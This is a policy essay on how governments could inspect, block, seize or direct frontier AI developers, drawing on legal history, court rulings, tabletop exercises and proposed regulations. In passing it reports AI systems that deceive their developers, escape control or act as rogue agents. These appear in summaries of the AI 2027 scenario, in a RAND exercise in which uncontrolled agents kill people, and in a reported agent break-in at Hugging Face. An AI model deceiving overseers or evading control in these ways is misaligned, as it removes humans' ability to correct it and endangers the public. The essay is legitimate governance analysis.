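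On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

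The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. That ruling does not affect other agencies or customers. Judge Lin's decision also remained in force in late September, when Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Katsas's reasoning could matter beyond this case, because it lets the government lawfully exclude a company over its model's built-in refusals. But excluding a company doesn't give the government control of its model. Seven months after the blacklisting, the Pentagon had won in court but still did not have the unrestricted Claude it had asked for. The threat of exclusion would work better on a company that depended on military orders than on one that investors valued at more than $900 billion.

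### The radio stations and the railways

The American government has taken over whole industries before. On 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson told the Navy to take the radio stations it needed and close the rest. The Radio Act of 1912 already allowed this in wartime, with just compensation for the owners. The Navy added about 50 commercial stations to its own network, and amateurs had to take down their aerials.

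In 1918 the Navy bought many of the stations, and its Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make government control permanent. Congress refused, and the Navy lost its monopoly when owners got the remaining stations back on 1 March 1920. By then naval officers had encouraged General Electric to set up RCA, a private company that kept foreigners from dominating American radio by buying out the British-controlled Marconi business in America.

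The Communications Act of 1934 contains a similar wartime power, which now covers wire as well as radio communications. A president might use it to cut a data centre off from the network, but calling the data centre itself a communications station would be a stretch.

Wilson took over the railways on 28 December 1917, when congestion was holding up freight for the war. He relied on a clause in a 1916 army funding act that let him take control of transport in wartime. His Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railways as one system, while shareholders kept their shares.

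In March 1918 Congress set the annual payment to each railway company at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The companies got them back on 1 March 1920, the same day as the radio stations. Costs had risen faster than fares and freight rates, and the government lost more than a billion dollars.

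Both takeovers began under laws that Congress had passed before the emergency, and the Supreme Court upheld federal control of the railways in 1919. In 1952, Truman tried to take over the steel mills without such a law.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, during the Korean War. Their union postponed a strike while a federal board studied the dispute. In March the board recommended higher pay and benefits. The companies would not agree unless they could raise prices by more than the government allowed, and the union called a strike for 9 April.

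On the evening of 8 April, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because he feared that soldiers in Korea would run short of ammunition. Little changed at the mills, because Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. Truman informed Congress the next day and invited it to overrule him, but it took no action.

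Company lawyers went to a judge's house that night. On 9 April one judge refused to intervene. Later that month a government lawyer told another judge, David Pine, that only elections and impeachment limited the President's executive power. Pine ruled against the government on 29 April, and the steelworkers walked out. An appeals court suspended his ruling the next day. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case and barred any change in pay until it ruled.

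The Court ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants to settle strikes. Black also wrote that the president's power as commander-in-chief did not allow him to take private property to keep factories at home running. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought the war and the practice of earlier presidents justified the seizure. Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling, 55 days after he had taken them, and a 53-day strike followed.

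Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted a president's actions into three categories:

1. The President acts with the permission of Congress, express or implied. His power is at its greatest, and a court will rarely stop him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
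3. The President acts against the will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed three laws dealing with such situations and Truman had followed none of them. As Roosevelt's Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had himself defended the seizure of a strike-bound aircraft factory, but he said that case was different, partly because the factory was working under government contracts.

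### Seizing a frontier developer

Suppose a president sent soldiers to a developer's offices and data centres to seize the model weights, without citing a statute. He would argue that Congress had never considered superintelligence, so the seizure fell in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has not spoken and the president's authority is uncertain. The developer would answer that Congress had considered the seizure of industry many times. Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse, kept a narrow one in section 18 of the Selective Service Act, and otherwise gave presidents the power to issue priority orders. The developer has the better argument, since Justices Black and Jackson reasoned in much the same way about the seizure of steel mills in Youngstown.

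A president who placed an order under section 18 and seized the company only after it refused would be in Jackson's first category, provided judges accepted that the law covers AI. He would also have a stronger case during an attack, because courts have long allowed presidents to repel attacks without waiting for Congress. Soldiers could then probably guard a data centre or disconnect it, but it's much less clear that he could legally keep the company afterwards.

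The steel case suggests that a court could act fast enough to matter, since the first hearing came within a day and a ruling against the President within three weeks. The steel companies got their mills back, but a judge who ordered officials to return a model's weights would have no simple way to check whether they had kept a copy. The developer's lawyers would therefore ask for an order on the first night, before anyone copied the weights. Judges might refuse, because they have often been reluctant to second-guess a president on national security.

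### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts usually set compensation at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so model weights and training methods probably count as property too. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies without paying their owners would need a constitutional amendment, or judges willing to overturn a lot of precedent.

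Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, according to The Straits Times. That is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and 1,200 times the $750 million that the Defense Production Act's fund can carry over from one year to the next. Buying three developers of that size would cost $2.7 trillion.

A court might arrive at a very different figure. Investors who buy a small stake set a price only for that stake, and nobody knows what the whole company would sell for. Judges normally ignore any rise in value caused by the government's own need for the property, and any fall caused by fear of the seizure. They would also have to decide how much a superintelligence is worth to a private owner if Congress could lawfully ban its use.

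Temporary control would be cheaper than a permanent takeover. If a court set the rent at 5 to 10% of the company's value, a year's control of a $900 billion developer would cost $45 billion to $90 billion. The railway formula, which averages past profits, wouldn't work for a company that has spent more than it earned. The owners could also claim for lost business. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owner compensation for lost customers as well as rent for the building.

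A government may be able to stop an AI project without paying compensation. In 1942 the US government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that this was not a taking, which would have required compensation, because officials had never occupied or used the mines. By the same reasoning, a government could inspect an AI project or halt a dangerous training run without buying the company, but it would have to pay to hold the weights or direct their use. A government short of money therefore has a reason to prefer regulation to ownership.

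Having to compensate the owners would not necessarily delay a seizure, since they can sue for payment afterwards. But Justice William Douglas argued in the steel seizure case that only Congress can authorise taking the property, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

### A new act of Congress

Congress could grant all four powers in one law, which would put the President in Jackson's first category. The 1916 law that Wilson used to take over the railways is a useful model, because it gave him the power in advance and limited it to wartime. An AI law could name a different trigger, such as evidence that a model had escaped its developer's control. It would still have to provide for compensation and respect free speech, and it could not punish a named company.

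Congress can pass laws quickly during a war. It passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than two months after Truman asked for it. Without that pressure, it took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946.

A law on AI would need support from both parties. Democrats won the House and Senate on 3 November 2026 and take over in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They and their independent allies had at least 55 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Democrats might be willing to let the government inspect and stop AI projects but not to let Trump direct those projects.

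### How China directs its companies

Chinese officials would have much less need to stretch old laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public if it could influence opinion. A mobilisation law from 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property in a national emergency. Together, these laws could give the government all four powers over a Chinese developer.

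The Chinese government also has influence inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and state investors sometimes buy a small "golden share" that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such a director can see plans and object to them long before the government would need to seize anything.

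Chinese regulators have stopped powerful companies at short notice. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. The following July they had app stores remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed its shares in New York. In the United States, either company could have asked a judge to suspend the order that week, but they had little hope of that in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party.

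Chinese law does provide for compensation when property is requisitioned, and lawyers disagree about how much the vaguely worded intelligence law requires. But a company that expects to lose a dispute with the state has little reason to test these limits. Using the powers harshly would also hurt Beijing's interests, because it needs private companies to compete with American ones and investors remember what happened to Ant. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ant's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting where Xi promised to support private business.

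## Why does intervention become harder the later it comes?

A president with a sound legal case for taking over an AI developer could still act too late to make a difference. The government would need people who understand the system, staff with security clearances and buildings secure against spies. Arranging these takes months or years, and the developer would keep improving the system in the meantime. If someone steals the model weights first, a takeover can't get them back. But some obstacles hardly grow with time, since a large data centre is as easy to find and disconnect late in a project as early on.

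### Recognising the moment

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. They call this last stretch the "runway", when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. Before that point, extra money does little because the problem has too small a "surface area", meaning too few parts that people can work on at the same time. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide up the work.

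At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, a share equal to about $80 billion when Levin and Maas wrote. They thought only a few rich states could afford such a project. No AI lab had raised even a few billion dollars a year, and they took this lack of heavy spending as a sign that the runway had not begun.

Private companies are now spending on AI at a scale that Levin and Maas expected only from a state. Business Standard's *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go* cites estimates that companies and investors could put as much as $10.3 trillion into AI between 2025 and 2032, an average of almost $1.3 trillion a year, or 16 times Levin and Maas's figure. Much of it will pay for data centres that serve ordinary customers, and investors may be wrong about what they are buying. Even so, a government can't assume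 that the final effort will begin with its own decision.

Levin and Maas also raise the possibility that a single discovery could turn existing computers into AGI, giving officials no warning. They consider this unlikely, since every comparable project they looked at needed large-scale engineering.

Even on a gradual path, officials would be looking at the wrong models, because companies use their strongest ones internally before releasing them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that does this. OpenBrain assures the government that its new model will refuse malicious requests, but it can't check whether the training worked. By January 2027, the next model has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, and OpenBrain updates its weights every day. If a government inspector spent a month testing one version, OpenBrain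 would have about 30 newer ones by the end.

A frightening incident might alert officials sooner without persuading them that it is time to take control. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, expects AI to scare people with hacking before bioweapons, and predicts intense pressure on governments to step in. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the US government did not take over any AI project in response.

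### What officials wanted in simulated crises

The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulated AGI crises to see what officials and analysts would want to know and do, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people play the President's most senior security advisers for two hours. They are briefed on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

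*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that resembles a late intervention. Players first learned that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for direct government support. The players had to judge whether both claims were true. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

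In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenario four times. In it, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players learn a week later that AI agents nobody controls carried it out. Before learning this, players could not agree on a response, because they would need to confront Beijing if China was responsible but work with it if a rogue AI was. Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, but noted that most people who could do this worked for private companies.

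Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in three exercises (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using a fictional model called FlowGPT. The government had funded and publicly supported the model's developer. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account. They also had no agreed definition of a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second half, a competitor publicly released the weights of an equally capable model, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

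These exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of what would happen in a real crisis. RAND's researchers wrote the crises to be difficult, and in the exercises described in the American reports, nobody played the company or the Chinese government, so no one could refuse an order or retaliate. Many of the players were also not officials. Across the four runs of the Los Angeles scenario, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and one run had only one person from government. But players on two continents and in several scenarios asked for much the same things, above all an independent way to judge a developer's claims.

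Governments are paying some attention. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the Prime Minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately. RAND's exercises have also moved beyond cyberattacks. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic.

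*AI 2027* takes the story further than a two-hour exercise would. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to improve the company's security, and the President authorises cyberattacks on its Chinese rival. Most of the public doesn't learn how far the research has gone until October, when an employee leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be deceiving the company. The government then joins a committee that oversees OpenBrain and has to decide whether the company should slow down while China is two months behind. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain carries on and loses control of the AI. In the other, it slows down and gets an obedient superintelligence, which leaves a few officials and executives with enormous power.

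The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but its detail is not evidence that its events are likely. It gives 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI at the time of writing, with later median estimates, and says the advances it places in that year could happen up to five times faster or slower. The scenario is useful for its order of events. The government gets closely involved after the theft and gets a formal role after the leak, when it has almost no time to use that role.

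### People who know the system

A government that takes over an AI company needs its researchers to explain how they trained the model, which tests it failed and which problems they have fixed only superficially. Written records rarely contain all of this. The government can't force a researcher to volunteer that last week's results looked strange, even if it has soldiers guarding the building. If even a few dozen essential people resigned in protest, the government might have the model's weights without knowing what to do next.

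Automation also makes late intervention harder because, when AI systems do most of the research, even the employees stop understanding it in detail. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers become managers of teams of AI agents. Officials who arrived at that stage would depend on staff who themselves had to ask the system what it was doing. A government that had placed its own experts in the project a year earlier would at least have people who remembered how the earlier models worked.

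Vetting staff could also take months. In early 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average for the fastest 90% of cases, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the US government's background checks. A frontier developer may employ several thousand people, many of them foreign nationals, who are generally not eligible for a clearance. Removing them might mean losing some of the project's best researchers.

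Officials can speed up vetting by granting interim clearances within weeks, starting with the most important people, or ignoring the process altogether. In July 1943 Groves ordered the army to clear Oppenheimer despite its security officers' objections to his communist associations, because he was essential to the bomb project. But hurried vetting is risky when one person could copy the model, and even careful vetting would not remove the risk. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave Moscow much of its information about the plutonium bomb, had passed British security checks.

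### Secure buildings

Companies can now build data centres quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got its first large cluster in Memphis running in 122 days, partly because it moved into an empty factory. OpenAI's partners began building a site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were running about 15 months later.

A site meant to keep out foreign intelligence services is likely to take longer, because the builders have to check workers and components as well as the finished building. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, broke ground on a data centre in Utah in January 2011, and electrical failures were still delaying its opening in October 2013. An 18-month programme for a secure AI site would therefore be fast for a government, even though companies usually build faster.

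The government could start by guarding the company's existing data centres. That would protect against an armed raid, but much less against an insider, a hacked supplier or a hidden device installed during construction. Moving the project to a more secure site later would interrupt the research at its most competitive stage, so leaders would have a reason to keep postponing the move.

### What a delay costs

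One rough way to measure how far a project advances while the government prepares to intervene is the length of task that AI can complete. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It doubles about every four months according to several recent estimates, including one from Anthropic in June 2026, and about every seven months according to METR's longer series, which starts in 2019.

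If the length doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2 to the power of *t*/*d*. At four months per doubling, the length doubles 18/4 = 4.5 times during an 18-month building programme, which multiplies it by about 23.

| Step | Time | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before acting | 120 days | 2 times | 1.5 times |
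| Top-secret clearance | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Secure data centre | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| From Einstein's letter reaching Roosevelt to Groves's appointment | 35 months | 430 times | 32 times |

Suppose officials ordered a secure site when AI could do a week's work on its own. At the faster rate, AI could do about five months' work on its own by the time the site was ready. A plan to guard the earlier system might not be adequate for its successor.

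The order of the steps also matters. If the government completed a 120-day review before it started building, the whole process would take 22 months, enough time for about five and a half doublings, or 45-fold growth. Starting to build during the review would avoid one doubling, but the government might waste some money if the review advised against a takeover.

The trend may not last. Shortages of power or chips could slow it, and automated research could make it steeper. METR also said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure results above 16 hours, a range the best models have reached. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can do a task 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous or as hard to guard. But how long the government takes to prepare matters even on the slower trend, because the tasks AI can do would become six times longer in the time needed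 to prepare a secure building.

### Theft before the takeover

Suppose a foreign state has a 3% chance of stealing a developer's best weights in any given month. The figure is illustrative, since nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate the real one. Over 18 months, the chance of at least one theft would be 42% (1 − 0.97¹⁸), and a government that took over in the last month could not undo a theft from the first 17.

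If AI keeps improving quickly and the developer fixes its security, a thief's copy of a stolen model is soon out of date. This limits the harm of waiting to intervene when the model is only a product. Waiting does much more harm if the model can do research, because the thief can use it to build a better one. In *AI 2027*, stealing OpenBrain's first research model would speed up China's research by almost 50%.

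The prospect of a takeover could also lead spies to steal a model sooner. Chinese spies in the scenario think they may be able to steal the weights only once, since OpenBrain will improve its security afterwards. They must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one, which OpenBrain may guard too well. If they heard that the army was about to take over security, they would have a strong reason to steal the weights before it did. A government that announced its plans before protecting the weights might therefore cause the theft it was trying to prevent.

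### When markets depend on AI

A government may hesitate to disrupt an industry that supports its voters' savings and its own tax revenue. The more investors put into AI, the more a sudden takeover could cost them. In November 2026, events at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, showed how strongly a president can react to such a loss.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate him, but unanimously did so on 23 November, as NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported. Trump had publicly campaigned for his return. "I spoke to them," he told CNBC, referring to the directors, and claimed that he had convinced them.

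Other major outlets confirm that he was closely involved, but not that he decided the outcome. In *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*, Haberman, Swan and Barnes reported that Vice President JD Vance got the board two things it needed: an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. They could not establish how much pressure the board needed, and its members have not explained why they changed their minds. *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, called such a campaign by a president unprecedented.

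Trump told CNBC that persuading the board was easier once the stock was falling "forty, fifty percent". Nvidia's shares had lost about 30% since Huang resigned, but nearly half since their peak in October, judging by the prices in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press story. They rose more than 31% on the day he returned, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 4.7%. Trump said that the market had "probably" influenced him, but that the long term mattered more. On 1 December, Casiano and Sorace (2026) reported a stronger claim in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*.

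Trump probably had other motives besides economic fears. Officials said he had acted over economic concerns, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). But Huang is also his friend, and Trump said he feared that China might hire Huang. Business Standard noted that Trump has reported millions of dollars in Nvidia investments. The government did not drop its investigations. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, the company where the suspected spy had worked.

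In this episode, a president got what he wanted from one of the world's most valuable companies within days, without using any of the legal powers he might need to seize an AI developer. But investors also wanted what he was pushing for. He would find it much harder to close a company's best project or remove a popular chief executive if share prices fell whenever he mentioned the plan.

The effect on markets would depend on the kind of intervention. Halting frontier training would threaten the sales of chipmakers and data-centre builders. A state project that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips might raise their share prices, even if it ruined the owners of one AI company. Dependence on markets could therefore lead a government to prefer a takeover that continues the race over one that stops it.

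### How rivals might react

When a government takes charge of a frontier project, it signals to its rivals that it thinks the project could decide a war. Levin and Maas expect incentives to change suddenly at this point. States give up little by cooperating while none of them can reach AGI quickly, but once one thinks it can, each government fears that the others will race for it. A late takeover would leave them little time to find an alternative to racing.

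Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a more dangerous reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the state would see the system as a threat to its survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.

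*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or damage chips. If that failed, it could openly attack power plants and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because a huge secret site would be an obvious target.

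It is difficult to deter a rival from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack its AI projects. Deterrence works best when each side knows what will provoke an attack, and it is hard to define when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for superintelligence. A rival might notice too late, or attack a harmless project. Bombing a data centre in Nevada would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so the threat may not be credible. An attack can even strengthen the programme it is meant to stop. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme.

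The risk of provoking a rival grows with delay, because the closer a project is to success, the less time the rival has to find out what it is for. Soldiers at the gates and researchers moving to a secret site would make a late takeover easy to notice. Beijing could ask for talks or speed up its own work if it thought superintelligence was years away, but sabotage might look like its last chance if it thought the United States was a month away. Washington would have the same fear if China took over its own leading developer first.

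### The case for waiting

Governments can act fast when they are frightened, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggests. Congress passed its main relief act 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The US government announced its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, in May, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. Supporters of waiting can argue that a clear emergency would remove most of the delays in the timetable, since officials could waive procurement rules, vet people overnight and take over existing buildings.

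But in 2020 the government found money faster than it found expertise or equipment. The first test kits it sent to state laboratories were faulty, and hospitals ran short of masks for months. The vaccines arrived quickly partly because scientists had spent years on the underlying technology. The pandemic response is good evidence that a frightened government can spend money, but weaker evidence that it can quickly learn to run something it doesn't understand.

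The best argument that late intervention can still work is that a developer can't hide a large data centre, so the government could cut off its power first and work out who should command the system later. This might not be enough if algorithms improved so much that a small cluster could run a dangerous model. But as long as the largest systems need the largest data centres, the government will probably still be able to stop a project after it can no longer understand it or keep its weights secret.

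Companies might also invite the government in. RAND's players faced a company that had asked for support, and a developer under attack from foreign spies might want protection. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI to reach a milestone called AIR-10. Assuming that this happened first in the United States, by 2035, they put the chance at 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%, so these are informed guesses. They thought that a government-led consortium (14%) or a single contractor (9%) was much more likely than a nationalised company (4%) or legal compulsion (3%). If companies were willing, the government would avoid some of the worst obstacles, including court challenges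 and resignations, but it would still need time for vetting and building.

Acting too early can also backfire. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year national programme to build "fifth generation" computers designed for logical reasoning. It produced useful research, but the industry went in another direction. The programme also alarmed Washington and helped to start a race. The Pentagon's research agency responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas consider an early attempt at AGI. They think the agency mistakenly believed that a large, well-funded project could already achieve it.

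A government that took over AI research in 2020 might have made a similar mistake, since many experts then doubted that training ever larger language models would be enough. This is a strong argument against directing the research early, but a much weaker one against inspecting the work or helping to protect the weights. Officials can do both without choosing a technical approach, and a rival has less to fear from an inspector than from a national race to superintelligence. A government that intervenes late would also struggle most to make up for missing inspections and security, since staff can't describe tests they have forgotten and officials can't take back a model that someone has already copied.

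## What can a government prepare beforehand, and what exists now?

The US government has made more progress with inspection than with the other three powers, but it still relies mostly on companies to let it in. It can stop the sale of a model only by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It has no standing arrangement for taking custody of a frontier developer's best weights or directing their use. The most detailed recent proposal for filling these gaps came from Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies the proposal would regulate.

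### Evaluators, tests and incident reports

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei called for such evaluators in a September 2026 essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to letting them in and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has started working with them, and he wants a law requiring every frontier company to do the same.

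Embedded evaluators could help with late intervention because they would learn about a model from the people who train it, instead of from a company's policy team, and would remember how earlier versions behaved. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the companies haven't fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because it would expose trade secrets. METR recently found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because Anthropic was using its own AI, but the company kept much of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

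Amodei uses bank supervision as his model. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, whereas evaluators at AI companies have access only with the companies' permission. Legal rights are not enough if supervisors don't act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, who had not made it fix the problems in time.

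The government's testing programme is voluntary. In August 2026 officials met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review the framework that Trump's June order had called for. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before its release. The capability threshold for the tests is classified, so researchers without a clearance may not know whether the model they are training is above it. The framework also gives a role to "trusted partners" outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that there are no established criteria for choosing these partners, and suggests that the government publish some and have federally funded research centres check the standards for the tests.

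A more serious gap is that the 30 days come just before release, when a company may already have used the model internally for months. The risk assessments Amodei proposes for training and internal use would help close this gap, since they would cover alignment, monitoring and security.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

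These reports could reveal a dangerous trend, but they are slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days. A company that discovered such an attack on the first day could report it ten days after it ended and still meet California's ordinary deadline.

### Powers to block, and a compulsory wait

Amodei's plan of 30 November would give American regulators new powers to block the use of a model, including a company's internal use. Government agencies or licensed testers would first examine the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Amodei would rather set limits on capabilities than on compute. He wants a qualified agency to choose the thresholds and doesn't propose any values, so we can't tell whether the law would stop any current model.

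Amodei's proposed compulsory wait would last 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. It would not apply to safety work, and an agency could extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait an experiment that may get longer. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

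A wait has more effect the faster AI research becomes. Suppose a company takes *b* days to build each new generation with help from the last one, then waits *w* days and does nothing else during that time. It can produce 365/(*b* + *w*) generations a year.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
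| 10 days | 36.5 a year | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, a company could go through no more than about four generations a year, however quickly its AI worked. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. These figures overstate the effect, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. A company could also avoid the wait by training a series of models, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

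Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety improved. Developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

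OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual next token (roughly, a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

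Perplexity is easy to measure and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, but it misses a lot. Companies teach a model to use tools and carry out long tasks mostly in later training, which can make it much more dangerous without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use other tests too. Its plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role, and so none of the four powers. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which seems a good reason to involve someone who can check.

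The European Union can already block AI models by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

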